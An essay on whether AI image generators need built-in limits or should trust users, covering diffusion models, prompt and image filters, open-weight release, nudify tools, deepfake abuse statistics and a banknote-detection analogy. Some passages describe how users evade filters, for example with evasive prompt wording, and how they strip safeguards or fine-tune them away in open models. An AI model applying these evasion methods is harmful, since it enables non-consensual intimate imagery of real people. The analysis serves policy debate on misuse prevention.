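# Built-in limits on AI image generators, or trust in the people who use them

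## How image generators work and where misuse can be stopped

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written description or alters a picture the user supplies. Suppose a woman uploads a holiday photo of herself and asks for a version with her in a red swimsuit, because she is thinking of buying one. A man uploads a photo of a colleague from her public profile and types the same words. Both times the program receives a photo of a clothed woman and the same sentence. The dispute is over whether it should refuse both requests, or carry out both and leave the man responsible for what he did.

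Some people want built-in limits on AI image generators, meaning any measures inside the tool or its service that stop or hinder some uses, whatever the user intends. Others want makers to leave the tools open and abusive users to face the consequences. An abusive user is someone who uses the tool to make an image that wrongs another person or breaks the law. Many positions lie in between. Which limits are possible depends on how the tools work and on whose computer they run.

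### From a sentence to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. The maker gathers a very large number of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, and adds random noise to each of them in steps until only noise remains. If x₀ is the original picture and ε the noise, the picture at step t is

x_t = a_t · x₀ + b_t · ε

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as b_t rises from 0 towards 1. The maker then trains a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers known as weights, to estimate ε from the noisy picture. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the estimates are good. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over a few dozen rounds, until it arrives at a clean picture that no camera ever took.

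A second component processes the words of the prompt. Chandra (2024), in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, names CLIP, a text-image encoder, as the milestone for this component. Such an encoder turns a caption into a list of numbers close to the numbers for matching pictures. The network uses the caption's numbers in every round to guide the removal of noise towards a picture that fits the words. Some newer generators instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, but limits can act at mostly the same points.

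Editing starts from the user's photo. In one method, the program adds noise only up to an intermediate t, so the face and pose survive while the details change. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes another method, inpainting, in which the model constructs a synthetic version of one region of an image. The region might be the clothes, and the rest of the photo stays the same. Current tools often need only the photo and a plain instruction, with no marked region.

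This difference matters a great deal for abuse. From text alone, a generator can produce a good likeness only of people whose photos were common in its training data, which in practice means famous people. With editing, it can depict anyone of whom a photo exists. Shultz (2026) points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that a single official portrait is enough for a member of parliament. Shultz's audit of 5,872 sitting parliamentarians in the European Union found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, or about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. Private people are exposed in the same way. A vengeful former partner once needed a real intimate photo, but *Traces of Abuse* (2026) describes how ordinary photos are now enough.

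Abusive users often ask for small edits. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined public requests made in February and March 2026 to Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. They looked for non-consensual intimate images, meaning nude or sexual images of a real person, whether real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Of the conversations that ended in such an image, 60.4% involved a request for more revealing clothing and 42.2% a request to remove clothes or increase nudity, though a conversation could fall into more than one category. Requests to swap clothes for swimwear, a real but less common form of abuse, appeared in 5.2%. Requests to undress someone, which are harder to interpret as innocent, were about eight times as common. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

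### Whose computer the model runs on

A hosted model runs on its maker's computers. The user sends a prompt and perhaps a photo over the internet and gets a picture back, so the maker can examine everything sent in either direction, keep a record, and close the accounts of users who break the rules. ChatGPT's image generator and Grok are both hosted. Hosting allows the maker to carry out these checks but doesn't guarantee that it will, as Grok shows.

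An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and alter. The best-known is Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in 2022. Once the files are on a user's machine, requests don't go to the maker, so the maker can't check them. Any safety filter that comes with the files is code that the user can delete. The user can also continue the training with a few hundred pictures they choose, a step known as fine-tuning, to put back material that the maker left out or add a particular person's face.

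People did this almost at once. Chandra recounts how a community called Unstable Diffusion ran the model with weaker safeguards to make sexual images, and how the website CivitAI came to offer thousands of models, including ones for pornography. Many people use such models without downloading anything, through websites that others have built around altered copies. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed public reports of harm in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found that all the "nudify" tools they could identify, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude, were built on open models such as Stable Diffusion. The operator of a nudify site could check requests, but would then be blocking the ones it makes money from. The maker of the original model has no technical means of controlling the site or its customers.

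### Where a limit can act

Misuse can first be stopped before the model is trained, when its maker can remove sexual or abusive pictures from the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's account of the safety measures in its image generator, describes filters for explicit material and personal information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international panel of experts, calls filtering sexual content an emerging and effective way to make non-consensual intimate images harder to produce. But filtering has limits. Chandra gives the example of a model trained on innocent pictures of beaches and, separately, of children at school or at play. The model can combine what it has learned from them into a sexualised picture of a child, yet leaving out either kind of picture would spoil the tool for everyone else. The maker also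 knows nothing about users' intentions at this stage, because there are no users yet.

The maker can also train the model further so that it answers certain prompts with a harmless picture. Fontana and colleagues mention SafeGen, a method that removes a model's internal representations of sexual imagery. Unlike any later check, limits in the weights and in the training data remain in place when the model is downloadable, at least until someone fine-tunes them away. But a model altered in this way treats the artist who wants a nude study and the man with his colleague's photo the same, because its input doesn't include their purposes.

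With a hosted model, the maker can next examine the prompt. A filter is a program that checks a prompt, an uploaded picture or a finished image and blocks it if it seems to break the rules. A refusal is the decision not to carry out the request. Early prompt filters looked for forbidden words. Microsoft's Bing generator blocked "twin towers" to prevent pictures of the attacks of September 11, 2001. OpenAI now has a language model read the whole request and compare it with the company's policies before the image model receives anything. A prompt can reveal the user's purpose, as when it asks for "my classmate" without clothes. If the user leaves the purpose out, the filter has only a description of a picture to check. A user can also hide the purpose with a phrase like "skin-colored sheer top", an example from Chandra.

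The uploaded picture needs to be checked both on its own and together with the prompt, because the two can be harmless separately but harmful in combination. A portrait is harmless, and so is "take off the jacket and everything under it" when the subject is a shop mannequin, but combining them could produce a nude image of the person in the portrait. OpenAI analyses the picture and prompt jointly to find malicious edits. An older technique, hashing, detects known illegal pictures by reducing an upload to a short fingerprint and comparing it with a list. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies, and a perceptual hash also finds near copies, but neither can detect a new photo of a new victim. A filter can estimate whether an upload shows a real person and whether that person looks like a child, but it cannot determine from the pixels whether the person is the user or has agreed to the edit.

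Evasive wording doesn't help a user get past a check on the finished image, because nudity is visible however the request was phrased. In ChatGPT, a monitoring model examines each picture before the user sees it and withholds those that break the rules. But the maker still can't tell from the picture how it will be used. The red swimsuit looks the same whether the user is planning their own wardrobe or trying to humiliate a colleague. Filters at all these points also miss some abusive requests and block some harmless ones.

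A user's intention shows best at the account level, where thirty swimsuit requests with photos of thirty different women are fairly good evidence, even though one such request proves very little. Fontana and colleagues found that abuse on Grok often involved a series of small edits, each a little more sexual than the last, and they recommend safeguards that cover the whole conversation. OpenAI says it suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern of misuse, although it says this about biological threats, not intimate images. This kind of limit requires a record of what people have asked for, and it does nothing about the first request from a new account.

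The last safeguard is to mark images to show where they came from. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark. C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record of origin to the image file, but a screenshot doesn't keep that record. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts an invisible watermark into the picture itself, which survives more handling. Skilled people can still remove watermarks, especially with open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Marks also identify only the tool, not the user's purpose. They can expose a fake news photo, but they do far less for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a nude that they all know is fake. They also do far less against child abuse material, which causes harm even when it is clearly labelled.

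### What people misuse the tools for

Non-consensual intimate images by definition use a real person's likeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated such an image of them.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material often involves real children, although a model can also compose a child who does not exist. Offenders often train models on pictures of real victims, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Offenders also take openly available photos of children and sexualise them, as the charity and Britain's National Crime Agency warned parents in the IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026). British law treats a generated picture that is indistinguishable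 from a photograph as if it were one. About 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the charity recorded in 2025 came from AI. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of the previous year. These figures count only images that analysts found, so better searching could explain part of the rise.

Impersonating a company director or a politician requires that person's face, but faking an event or object doesn't require any real person's face. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a case in which scammers reportedly used a generated image of a couple's missing puppy to ask them for a vet's fee, and another in which a picture of a homeless man who did not exist was used to support false reports of burglary and sexual battery. A limit on editing photos of real people would not have stopped the picture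 of the invented man or most pictures of invented disasters.

Harassment usually depends on the target's likeness, because its point is to hurt a particular person. It overlaps heavily with intimate images, as when pupils make fake nudes of a classmate.

Nobody can say with confidence how common each kind of misuse is. Marchal and Xu (2024) made an early attempt at Google DeepMind in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*. They studied nearly 200 media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that impersonation was the most frequent tactic. Li and colleagues later coded 499 incidents, 93 of them from systems that produce images and the rest from text, audio, video and mixed systems. They attributed 198 to malicious use and counted 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 46 of sexualisation and 12 of harassment or intimidation. Of the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database,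 a public register, between May and July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under synthetic sexual abuse, but warned that these groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research. All three counts include only cases that somebody made public. A deepfake of a chief executive is more likely to reach the newspapers than a fake nude that a teenager is too frightened to report, so sexual abuse probably makes up a larger share of misuse than it does of these counts.

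That problem is less serious for one of Li and colleagues' findings, that most of the harm in their incidents fell on people who had not used the system. Hidden cases of sexual abuse would only strengthen this finding. People who take up a risky technology normally bear a good part of the risk, which gives them a reason to be careful, but users of image generators bear very little of it.

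## The case for relying on users

On August 22, 2022, the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Its best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's computers. DALL-E 2 also would not depict particular people or politically sensitive topics such as Ukraine, Parmy Olson wrote in the Taipei Times (2022). Stability AI supplied a filter for sexual images that users could adjust or remove, and a licence that, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, focused on ethical and legal use as "your responsibility". Some people reportedly used the model to make pornography and deepfakes. Stability AI's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told TechCrunch in response to such criticism that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity" (quoted in Smith, 2023, *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong',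 says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*).

The remark is blunt, but there is a serious position behind it, with four separate premises:

1. The person who chooses an act is responsible for it, whatever tool they use.
2. Almost all users are harmless, and nobody should treat them as suspects because of the few who aren't.
3. A company has no business deciding what other people may depict.
4. Open tools spread the benefits of AI and stop a few firms from controlling it.

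Supporters of relying on users argue that makers should release AI image generators without built-in limits, and that users who abuse them should be held responsible. Supporters usually present the premises of this argument together, but someone can accept one and reject another, and each is a reason to oppose different limits.

### Pens, cameras and Photoshop

Mostaque said it is "peoples' responsibility" whether they are ethical, moral and legal in using the technology, in a statement quoted in Sun's *Complexities in Generative AI Art*. Elon Musk has since said much the same about Grok. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, developed the idea in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a document it gave the US House of Representatives in May 2023. The company described AI as the latest in a line of assistive technologies that includes paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and argued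 that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material".

A man can draw his colleague naked, photograph her through a window, or use Photoshop to put her face on another woman's body. All three acts wrong her, and we blame the man, not the companies that sold him the tools. If he uses an image generator instead, his intention and the injury to her are the same. It's hard to see why a newer tool should make him less guilty.

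The usual reply is that the older tools required skill and time. In *you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*, Weatherbed gives the example of making someone look like a drug user. With Photoshop, which cost $263.88 a year, the faker must find pictures of drug equipment with the right angle and lighting, cut them out, match the colours and add shadows. On a Google Pixel 9 phone, Weatherbed's colleague Chris Welch tapped an area of a photo and typed a description of a syringe and some lines of crumbled chalk.

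The effort of faking an image mainly stops people who want to do it only a little. A teenager who would never spend several evenings learning to blend skin tones might well type one sentence to humiliate a classmate. A professional fraudster or a government's propaganda office could always pay somebody with the skill, so a generator mostly saves them money. The reply that generators make abuse easier is therefore strongest for impulsive abuse of private people and much weaker for organised deception.

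Generators also let many people use one person's skill. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times per variant. A skilled Photoshop user can post a finished fake, but other people can't use it to make their own. Download counts don't show how people used the variants, or how many would otherwise have managed with Photoshop, but they make it hard to argue that generators have merely replaced one editing tool with another.

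Defenders of open tools reasonably answer that the lack of a skill barrier is also the tools' main benefit. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, an amateur illustrator with modest drawing skills describes asking a young daughter what she wants to see a panda doing and then producing the picture. In The Verge's *Anyone can use this AI art generator*, Mostaque said that people aged from three to ninety had been able to create for the first time, and that some had created "amazingly hateful things". If makers brought the old difficulty back for everyone, harmless uses like the panda pictures would become harder too. The argument about the missing skill barrier can therefore justify only limits that make abuse harder and leave most other uses easy, and whether such limits exist depends on how well filters work.

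Defenders also point out that society survived Photoshop. Weatherbed answers that Photoshop did lasting harm, citing *GQ*, which slimmed Kate Winslet on its cover in 2003 without telling her. That example arguably supports the defenders, because the magazine's staff chose to alter the picture and its editor publicly defended the choice. France responded to retouching with a law requiring disclosure, which regulates how people use the software rather than what it can do.

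A more serious weakness in comparing a generator to a pen is that the generator fills in whatever the user leaves out, so the user doesn't always determine the content. Stability AI's own document for the House includes a generated hand with nine fingers as an example of a mistake that image models make. Weatherbed mentions accusations that AI tools gave women larger breasts and revealing clothes that nobody had asked for.

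The High Court in London considered this question in November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced pictures with Getty's watermark, and Stability AI argued that the users were responsible. The judge rejected that argument. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, she held that users who type a prompt within the terms of use do not thereby control the model's outputs, which depended on training data that Stability AI had chosen. But the court left room to hold users responsible if they deliberately seek infringing pictures, according to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*. The ruling on this point also concerned only trade marks, and SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* describes the infringements as "quite limited". The ruling counts against the claim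 that users determine everything in a picture, but it does little to excuse a user who deliberately requests a nude picture of a colleague.

The neutral-tool argument is a better defense for the maker of a downloadable model than for the operator of a hosted service like Grok. A pen maker's part ends with the sale, but a hosted service produces every picture on the operator's computers, at the operator's expense. That makes the operator more like a photo lab filling orders than a pen maker.

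### Suspects and censors

In the week of the release, Mostaque told Olson that he expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. Nobody in the dispute doubts that most users are harmless, and those users have a fair complaint about filters. A woman who uploads her own photo and asks for a red swimsuit has done nothing wrong. If a filter blocks her request, it does so because of what certain men do with photos of other women.

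I think the word "suspects" makes this complaint sound worse than it is.

A shop that asks every young customer for proof of age doesn't accuse any of them of lying. The case against a limit rests on how often it refuses harmless people and how much they must reveal about themselves. That burden can be heavy, but it varies from limit to limit.

Mostaque's objection to company control was broader. He told Olson that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control these models, and on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (2022) he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression". Part of the objection is that company control is paternalistic, meaning that it restricts people for their own good. Suppose an adult wants a gory battle scene, or a nude of someone who doesn't exist, for private use. A company that refuses is protecting either the adult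 from their own taste or itself from bad publicity, and neither is a strong reason to override the adult's choice. Refusing to depict the war in Ukraine is open to the same objection, and it also deprives people of a way to comment on the war.

The charge of paternalism fails when the image shows a real person who hasn't agreed to it. A company that refuses a man's request for a fake nude of his colleague is protecting her, not him. She should have at least as much say as he does in how the tool uses her photo.

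Removing the company's veto does not give the public the decision either. Olson objected that democracy needs governance, and saw little oversight of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque replied that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on the chat forum Discord when a release would be safe. But these people were self-appointed too, and enthusiasm for the tool is a poor qualification to speak for those it might harm.

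Stability AI soon began making such decisions itself. Three months after the release, it made nudity and pictures of celebrities harder to produce in version 2, Fortune (2022) reported. Mostaque told Mercury that the company had removed sexual content mainly to make people less likely to use the model to create sexual images of children. He added that anyone could retrain the model on pictures they chose. This compromise is coherent, but it means accepting that a company may sometimes decide what its model will depict.

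### Openness and the few large firms

The argument for openness is mainly about who controls access to image models. In January 2023, people in Ukraine could not use ChatGPT, and Mostaque told Smith that this was "fundamentally wrong". If OpenAI were the only provider of image models, he said, a whole country under attack would lose these creative tools. OpenAI answered that conditions in certain countries made it difficult to offer access. The exclusion illustrates the danger of depending on one firm, although it had nothing to do with filtering abuse.

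Mostaque put the general case for open models to a US Senate subcommittee on May 13, 2023. Stability AI (2023) argued that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws but may have to trust the developer of a closed one. A bank can adapt an open model without handing its customers' data to another company. Small developers can build on it without paying to train their own, a cost the company's head of public policy later put at tens of millions of dollars. The argument was probably more than a sales pitch, since Mostaque said when he resigned in March 2024 that he would work on the concentration of power in AI, according to Fortune (2024).

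Some of these benefits, such as the bank's, have more to do with language models than with image generators. More importantly, the benefits come from publishing the weights, not from leaving out limits. A maker can remove sexual pictures from the training data and still publish the model, and Stability AI told the Senate that it filtered unsafe images from its training data. Openness conflicts only with limits that require every request to pass through the maker's computers. This argument doesn't support a hosted generator with few limits, because one firm still controls it and outsiders still can't inspect it.

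### Who has to prove their case

In *Acceleration AI Ethics* (2023), the philosopher James Brusseau based a theory on Stability AI's practice. He began with a letter in which Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress, urged the US government to control the release of unsafe models and named Stable Diffusion as an example. Brusseau describes pasting the letter's text into Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E. DALL-E returned a picture of a puppy and a kitten with a message that the request might break its content policy, and Stable Diffusion returned a ghostly picture without much meaning. In Brusseau's view, OpenAI refused because a picture might do harm, without evidence that any had been done.

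Brusseau's "acceleration ethics" consists of five claims. Uncertainty about what people will do with a new tool is a reason to go ahead. Innovation has value in itself. When AI causes problems, the remedy is more AI, developed faster. Rules should grow out of what many users do rather than being set in advance by a few experts. Ethicists should work alongside engineers and not police them from outside.

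Most importantly, acceleration ethics shifts the burden of proof. Under conventional AI ethics, designers must show why their project should not be restricted. OpenAI accepted that burden when it initially limited its generator to 400 users and had people review the pictures. Under acceleration ethics, the default is to develop and release, and those who want restrictions must give persuasive reasons for them.

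The case for relying on users has some merit. Critics can imagine more harms before a release than any maker can disprove. A rule requiring proof of safety might have kept the camera off the market.

The value of innovation is a reason to build a model, but it isn't the reason Brusseau needs for distributing the model without limits. He compares AI to art, which is worth making even before the public sees it. But the value of painting a picture doesn't settle where the painter may hang it.

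A burden of proof also decides a question only while evidence is missing. In 2022 critics had to predict what people would do with Stable Diffusion, but they can now point to the ten-country survey on generated intimate images. Brusseau accepts that good enough reasons can justify stopping, so limits on sexual images of real people could pass his test even if limits on political satire did not.

The rule also determines who loses out while the evidence accumulates. If makers must wait, would-be users go without a useful tool for some months, but if critics must wait, other people suffer the abuse that will eventually serve as proof. Brusseau compares acceleration to surfing a big wave, where the only way out is forward. The comparison leaves out the harm to other people, because a surfer risks only his own safety.

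Brusseau gives two examples of fixing AI with more AI. Stability AI offered a $200,000 prize for a deepfake detector, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method that alters a photo's pixels to disrupt AI editing. He grants that both approaches may fail outside the laboratory. A detector, like a watermark, does little against a nude that everyone already knows is fake, and altering pixels protects only photos treated before the abuser got them.

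### Blame and duty

Users plainly bear blame for what they make with image generators, which is why courts can punish abusive users and why xAI could sue one. Defenders of open tools often infer from this that the tools' makers owe nothing to the people in the pictures, without noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose a locksmith cuts keys from photographs that customers send in. Most customers have lost their own key, but a few have photographed a neighbour's. If one of them burgles the neighbour's house, he is fully responsible, but the neighbour can still fairly complain that the locksmith never asked whose key it was. Holding the burglar fully responsible doesn't reduce the locksmith's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

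A blackmailer who writes a threatening letter is as responsible for his crime as the burglar is for his, but hardly anyone would say that the company that made his pen failed in a duty. Since the user is fully to blame in both cases, the user's blame can't explain why only the locksmith owed the victim something. The two businesses differ in what they could foresee and what they could have done about it at a reasonable cost.

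In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks set out Stability AI's position in late 2023 as four lines of defence: developers make models safer before release, hosting services filter prompts and images, the law governs what users do, and AI tools help detect the remaining misuse. The company therefore did not argue for relying on users alone. Brooks compared AI with screwdrivers and other technologies that can be used for good or ill, but conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. He concluded that existing AI should remain "a presumptively open technology", which allows for exceptions if the evidence supports them.

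The company has since moved further from its 2022 position. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans users from making sexually explicit content or bypassing safeguards, even when they run the model on their own computers. The change may be due to commercial and legal pressure, so it doesn't refute the original argument. On private computers, the new rules depend on users' honesty, much as the first licence did. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin complained that nobody could penalise users who ignored that licence.

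Defenders of open tools can still argue that makers should leave limits out because limits stop too little abuse or interfere with too much harmless use. That argument might succeed, but it needs evidence about the effects of limits, which the guilt of abusive users doesn't provide.

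## The case for building limits into the tool

Supporters of built-in limits argue that the makers of image generators, like a locksmith who cuts keys from photographs, can foresee abuse and prevent much of it with reasonable effort.

Makers foresaw that their image generators could be abused, since OpenAI and Stability AI both had filters for sexual images in 2022.

The maker of a hosted model is also the only party besides the user who is present at every request. When a man uploads his colleague's photo, she doesn't know, and neither do the police or the website where he plans to post the result. There are also far fewer makers than users. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a set of policy proposals, describes a supply chain that begins with a small number of companies and ends with billions of people who could make a deepfake. A government can check whether a few companies have installed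 a limit, but it can't watch billions of people. The maker of an open-weight model loses its chance to act once the model is released, so by the same reasoning it should take more care beforehand.

Prevention matters most when nobody can undo the harm. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, 2022) describes what happened to a journalist after a fake sex video of her spread online. Strangers sent her death threats, and someone published her home address with false advertisements offering her for sex. She stopped writing for months. A court can punish whoever made such a video, but it can't make viewers forget it. This argument is weaker for fraud, because a bank can at least refund a customer tricked by a fake picture. But there is another reason to act early against deception. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who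 leaked the company's internal documents, told Canadian parliamentarians that people probably won't be able to tell reliably whether a picture is real (openparliament.ca, 2024).

The woman in the photo, who bears the risk, also never accepted the tool's terms. Casper and colleagues show that American consumer law offered little to someone in her position. When the social network Google Buzz revealed Gmail users' most frequent contacts in 2010, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deceptive because Google had made promises about privacy. OpenAI and Stability AI told users to generate appropriate content but promised nothing about how their models would behave, so the same reasoning did not apply to them. Casper and colleagues conclude that society should demand basic safety before release, whatever a company has promised.

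### OpenAI's ten measures

Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, Casper and colleagues cited DALL-E 2 as evidence that a company could prevent most abuse of its own tool if it tried. They listed ten measures OpenAI had taken. It removed offensive material from the training data, tested the model internally, and had an independent red team look for ways to misuse it. It kept the model's weights and design private. To get access, users had to give an email address, explain why they wanted to use the model, and wait, although OpenAI had dropped the waiting period by late September 2022. Filters checked prompts for explicit content and famous names, and other filters checked the finished images. OpenAI suspended or banned users who entered too many suspicious prompts, and it kept updating the system as new problems appeared.

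Only the filters checked individual prompts or pictures. The sign-up form and the waiting period slowed everyone down, which probably deterred some people who would have abused the tool on impulse.

The measures seem to have worked. Reddit users reported that prompts such as "transparent swimsuit" failed and often got them banned. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had made particularly offensive content with DALL-E 2. They admit that this evidence is anecdotal, and anyone who succeeded had good reason to keep quiet. The same strict measures also kept people from making pictures about Ukraine.

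Casper and colleagues nevertheless judged that OpenAI had failed, because it published enough about its methods to help others build a similar model without the limits. They held OpenAI, Stability AI and the website Hugging Face, which distributed Stable Diffusion, jointly responsible for the resulting harm. In their view, a company is responsible for all the foreseeable consequences of releasing a system, including uses it forbids, and adding a safeguard that plainly won't work doesn't excuse it.

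The charge is much stronger against Stability AI than against OpenAI. Stability AI released the model that people abused, with a filter that it knew users could switch off. OpenAI only showed that such a model was possible and described roughly how to build one. If that makes researchers responsible for whatever others do with the idea, very few could publish in this field. Casper and colleagues accept much of this consequence, since they want researchers to cut back on work like DALL-E 2. Their complaint about OpenAI's report on DALL-E 2's risks is easier to accept, since the report hardly mentioned imitators even though others had already copied the company's language model GPT-3.

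### Three principles for makers

Casper and colleagues propose that every maker should narrow what a model can do, limit access to it, and give a full account of its drawbacks and benefits.

A maker can narrow a model's function by training it on fewer kinds of pictures or penalising it during training for producing anything outside its purpose. The restriction must also be hard to remove by hacking or fine-tuning. A model that can only draw scientific diagrams can't be used to undress anyone, but some narrow functions still allow harm. If a clothing shop offered a tool that only showed customers in its swimwear, the man with his colleague's photo could use it to see that colleague in swimwear without bypassing any restriction.

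Limits on access include filters, restrictions on who may use a model, and secrecy about how it works. Casper and colleagues argue that even a limit people can get around may hinder abuse by making it take more effort. They also warn that a single weak point can undo these limits. Stability AI had planned to give Stable Diffusion's weights first to people who applied and explained their purpose, but someone leaked the files a few days before the release.

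The account of costs and benefits puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release a model, whereas Brusseau's acceleration ethics puts it on the critics. Casper and colleagues thought DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion did not meet that burden. They were "not convinced of any fundamental social benefits" beyond entertainment, and they thought entertainment was unlikely to outweigh the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes.

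Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that somebody in the 1910s could have said the same of film, which was entertaining but also useful for propaganda. Another hoped that good pictures would replace lecture slides full of text. Casper and colleagues replied that film's educational uses would have been obvious even in 1910, and that a model trained on diagrams would be enough for the slides.

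The readers were right about the benefits of image generators. Entertainment is a large part of what makes life pleasant, and nobody can list all the uses of a general tool in its first months. Supporters of limits can accept this, because if image generators were worthless, it would make more sense not to build them than to limit them.

A reader also mentioned that society allows cameras even though some people use them for voyeurism. But some cameras have built-in limits, so the example helps defenders of open tools less than it seems to. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter sound that the owner can't normally switch off, because manufacturers wanted to deter secret photos. The sound also affects people with harmless reasons to want silence, such as a parent photographing a sleeping baby.

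### Guards and seals

Manufacturers often add a safeguard to every product because of what a few people will do. Medicine bottles have child-resistant caps, although many buyers have no small children at home and some have arthritis that makes the caps hard to open. In 1982 someone killed seven people in the Chicago area by putting cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and American regulators then required tamper-resistant packaging for many over-the-counter medicines.

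People accept these guards, much as they accept age checks in shops, because the guards are a small burden and leave the product working. A guard that kept a saw from cutting wood would be useless, and a filter that refused half of all harmless swimsuit requests would be nearly as bad. The comparison supports some limits, but it doesn't show that any particular filter is good enough.

Caps and seals also mostly protect buyers and their families, while a limit on an image generator restricts the buyer to protect other people. Photo editors and copiers already have a limit like this, which stops people from copying banknotes.

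### Banknotes in photo editors

Photoshop won't open a detailed picture of a banknote. According to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, the company added this counterfeit deterrence system at the request of a group of central banks. The group grew out of a study of colour copiers and scanners that central banks began in the early 1990s, according to Currency News. The system's main developer is Digimarc, a digital watermarking company in Oregon. Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the company has worked with the central banks for almost 30 years and that 41% of its 2025 revenue came from them.

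Copiers and photo editors recognise banknotes in different ways. Some colour copiers detect a pattern of five small circles. Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University, who first noticed the pattern on euro notes, named it the "constellation EURion", according to Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency*. On the $20 bill of 2003, the circles are the zeros in the small yellow 20s on the back. In *Software Detection of Currency*, Murdoch (2004) blanked out the circles on a picture of a ten-pound note and found that photo-editing software still recognised the note. The software relies instead on a watermark that the central banks work into the note's artwork, as Currency News describes.

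Adobe put the system into Photoshop CS in 2003 without telling its customers. It admitted this in January 2004, after a customer asked in a support forum why the program behaved oddly with a picture of a $20 bill, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. Adobe said the check slowed the program by a fraction of a second and that the average customer would never encounter it.

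Jason Sheldon's design firm made advertisements and record covers with pictures of banknotes and had the Bank of England's written permission to do so. Photoshop blocked the pictures anyway, according to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004). Adobe's support staff suggested asking the Bank of England for special notes that the program would accept, but the bank had never heard of any.

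The software had recognised Sheldon's banknotes correctly. Murdoch could not make it mistake another picture for money, and Adobe had rejected earlier versions for making that mistake too often. The problem was that a picture of a banknote doesn't show whether the user has permission to copy it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the system reduced counterfeiting. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), written by a committee of experts, says such limits "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but would not stop a determined hacker. It gives no figures for the effect. The council's earlier report, *Is That Real?* (2006), warned that without such figures there was no definitive way to know how well any security feature worked.

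National statistics don't settle the matter either. The digitally produced share of counterfeits found in the United States rose from under 1% in 1995 to 54% in 2005, but this doesn't necessarily show that the blocks failed, because digital methods had spread before Photoshop CS appeared. In fiscal year 2001, 93% of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down used them. Counterfeits have since become rarer, falling from one in 10,000 notes in the United States in 2005 to no more than about one in 40,000, according to Judson's *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (2025). Judson gives part of the credit to more secure notes and public education, and doesn't discuss blocks in copiers or software. The first of those new notes came out in October 2003. Photoshop CS appeared the same month, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital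 counterfeiters* (2004), so the effects of the notes and the software block would be hard to separate even in a careful study of national figures.

Banknote detection shows that software companies can build a limit into a general tool and keep it for more than twenty years without much trouble for most users, but it is poor evidence that such a limit prevents crime.

### Why people are harder to protect than banknotes

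A banknote's issuer publishes only a few fixed designs and can add marks that make them easier to recognise. *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents* (2004) proposed simple changes to banknotes for this purpose. Nobody can redesign a face this way, and a person looks different in every photo. A service could keep a register of people who want protection, but it would then have to identify the people in every uploaded photo.

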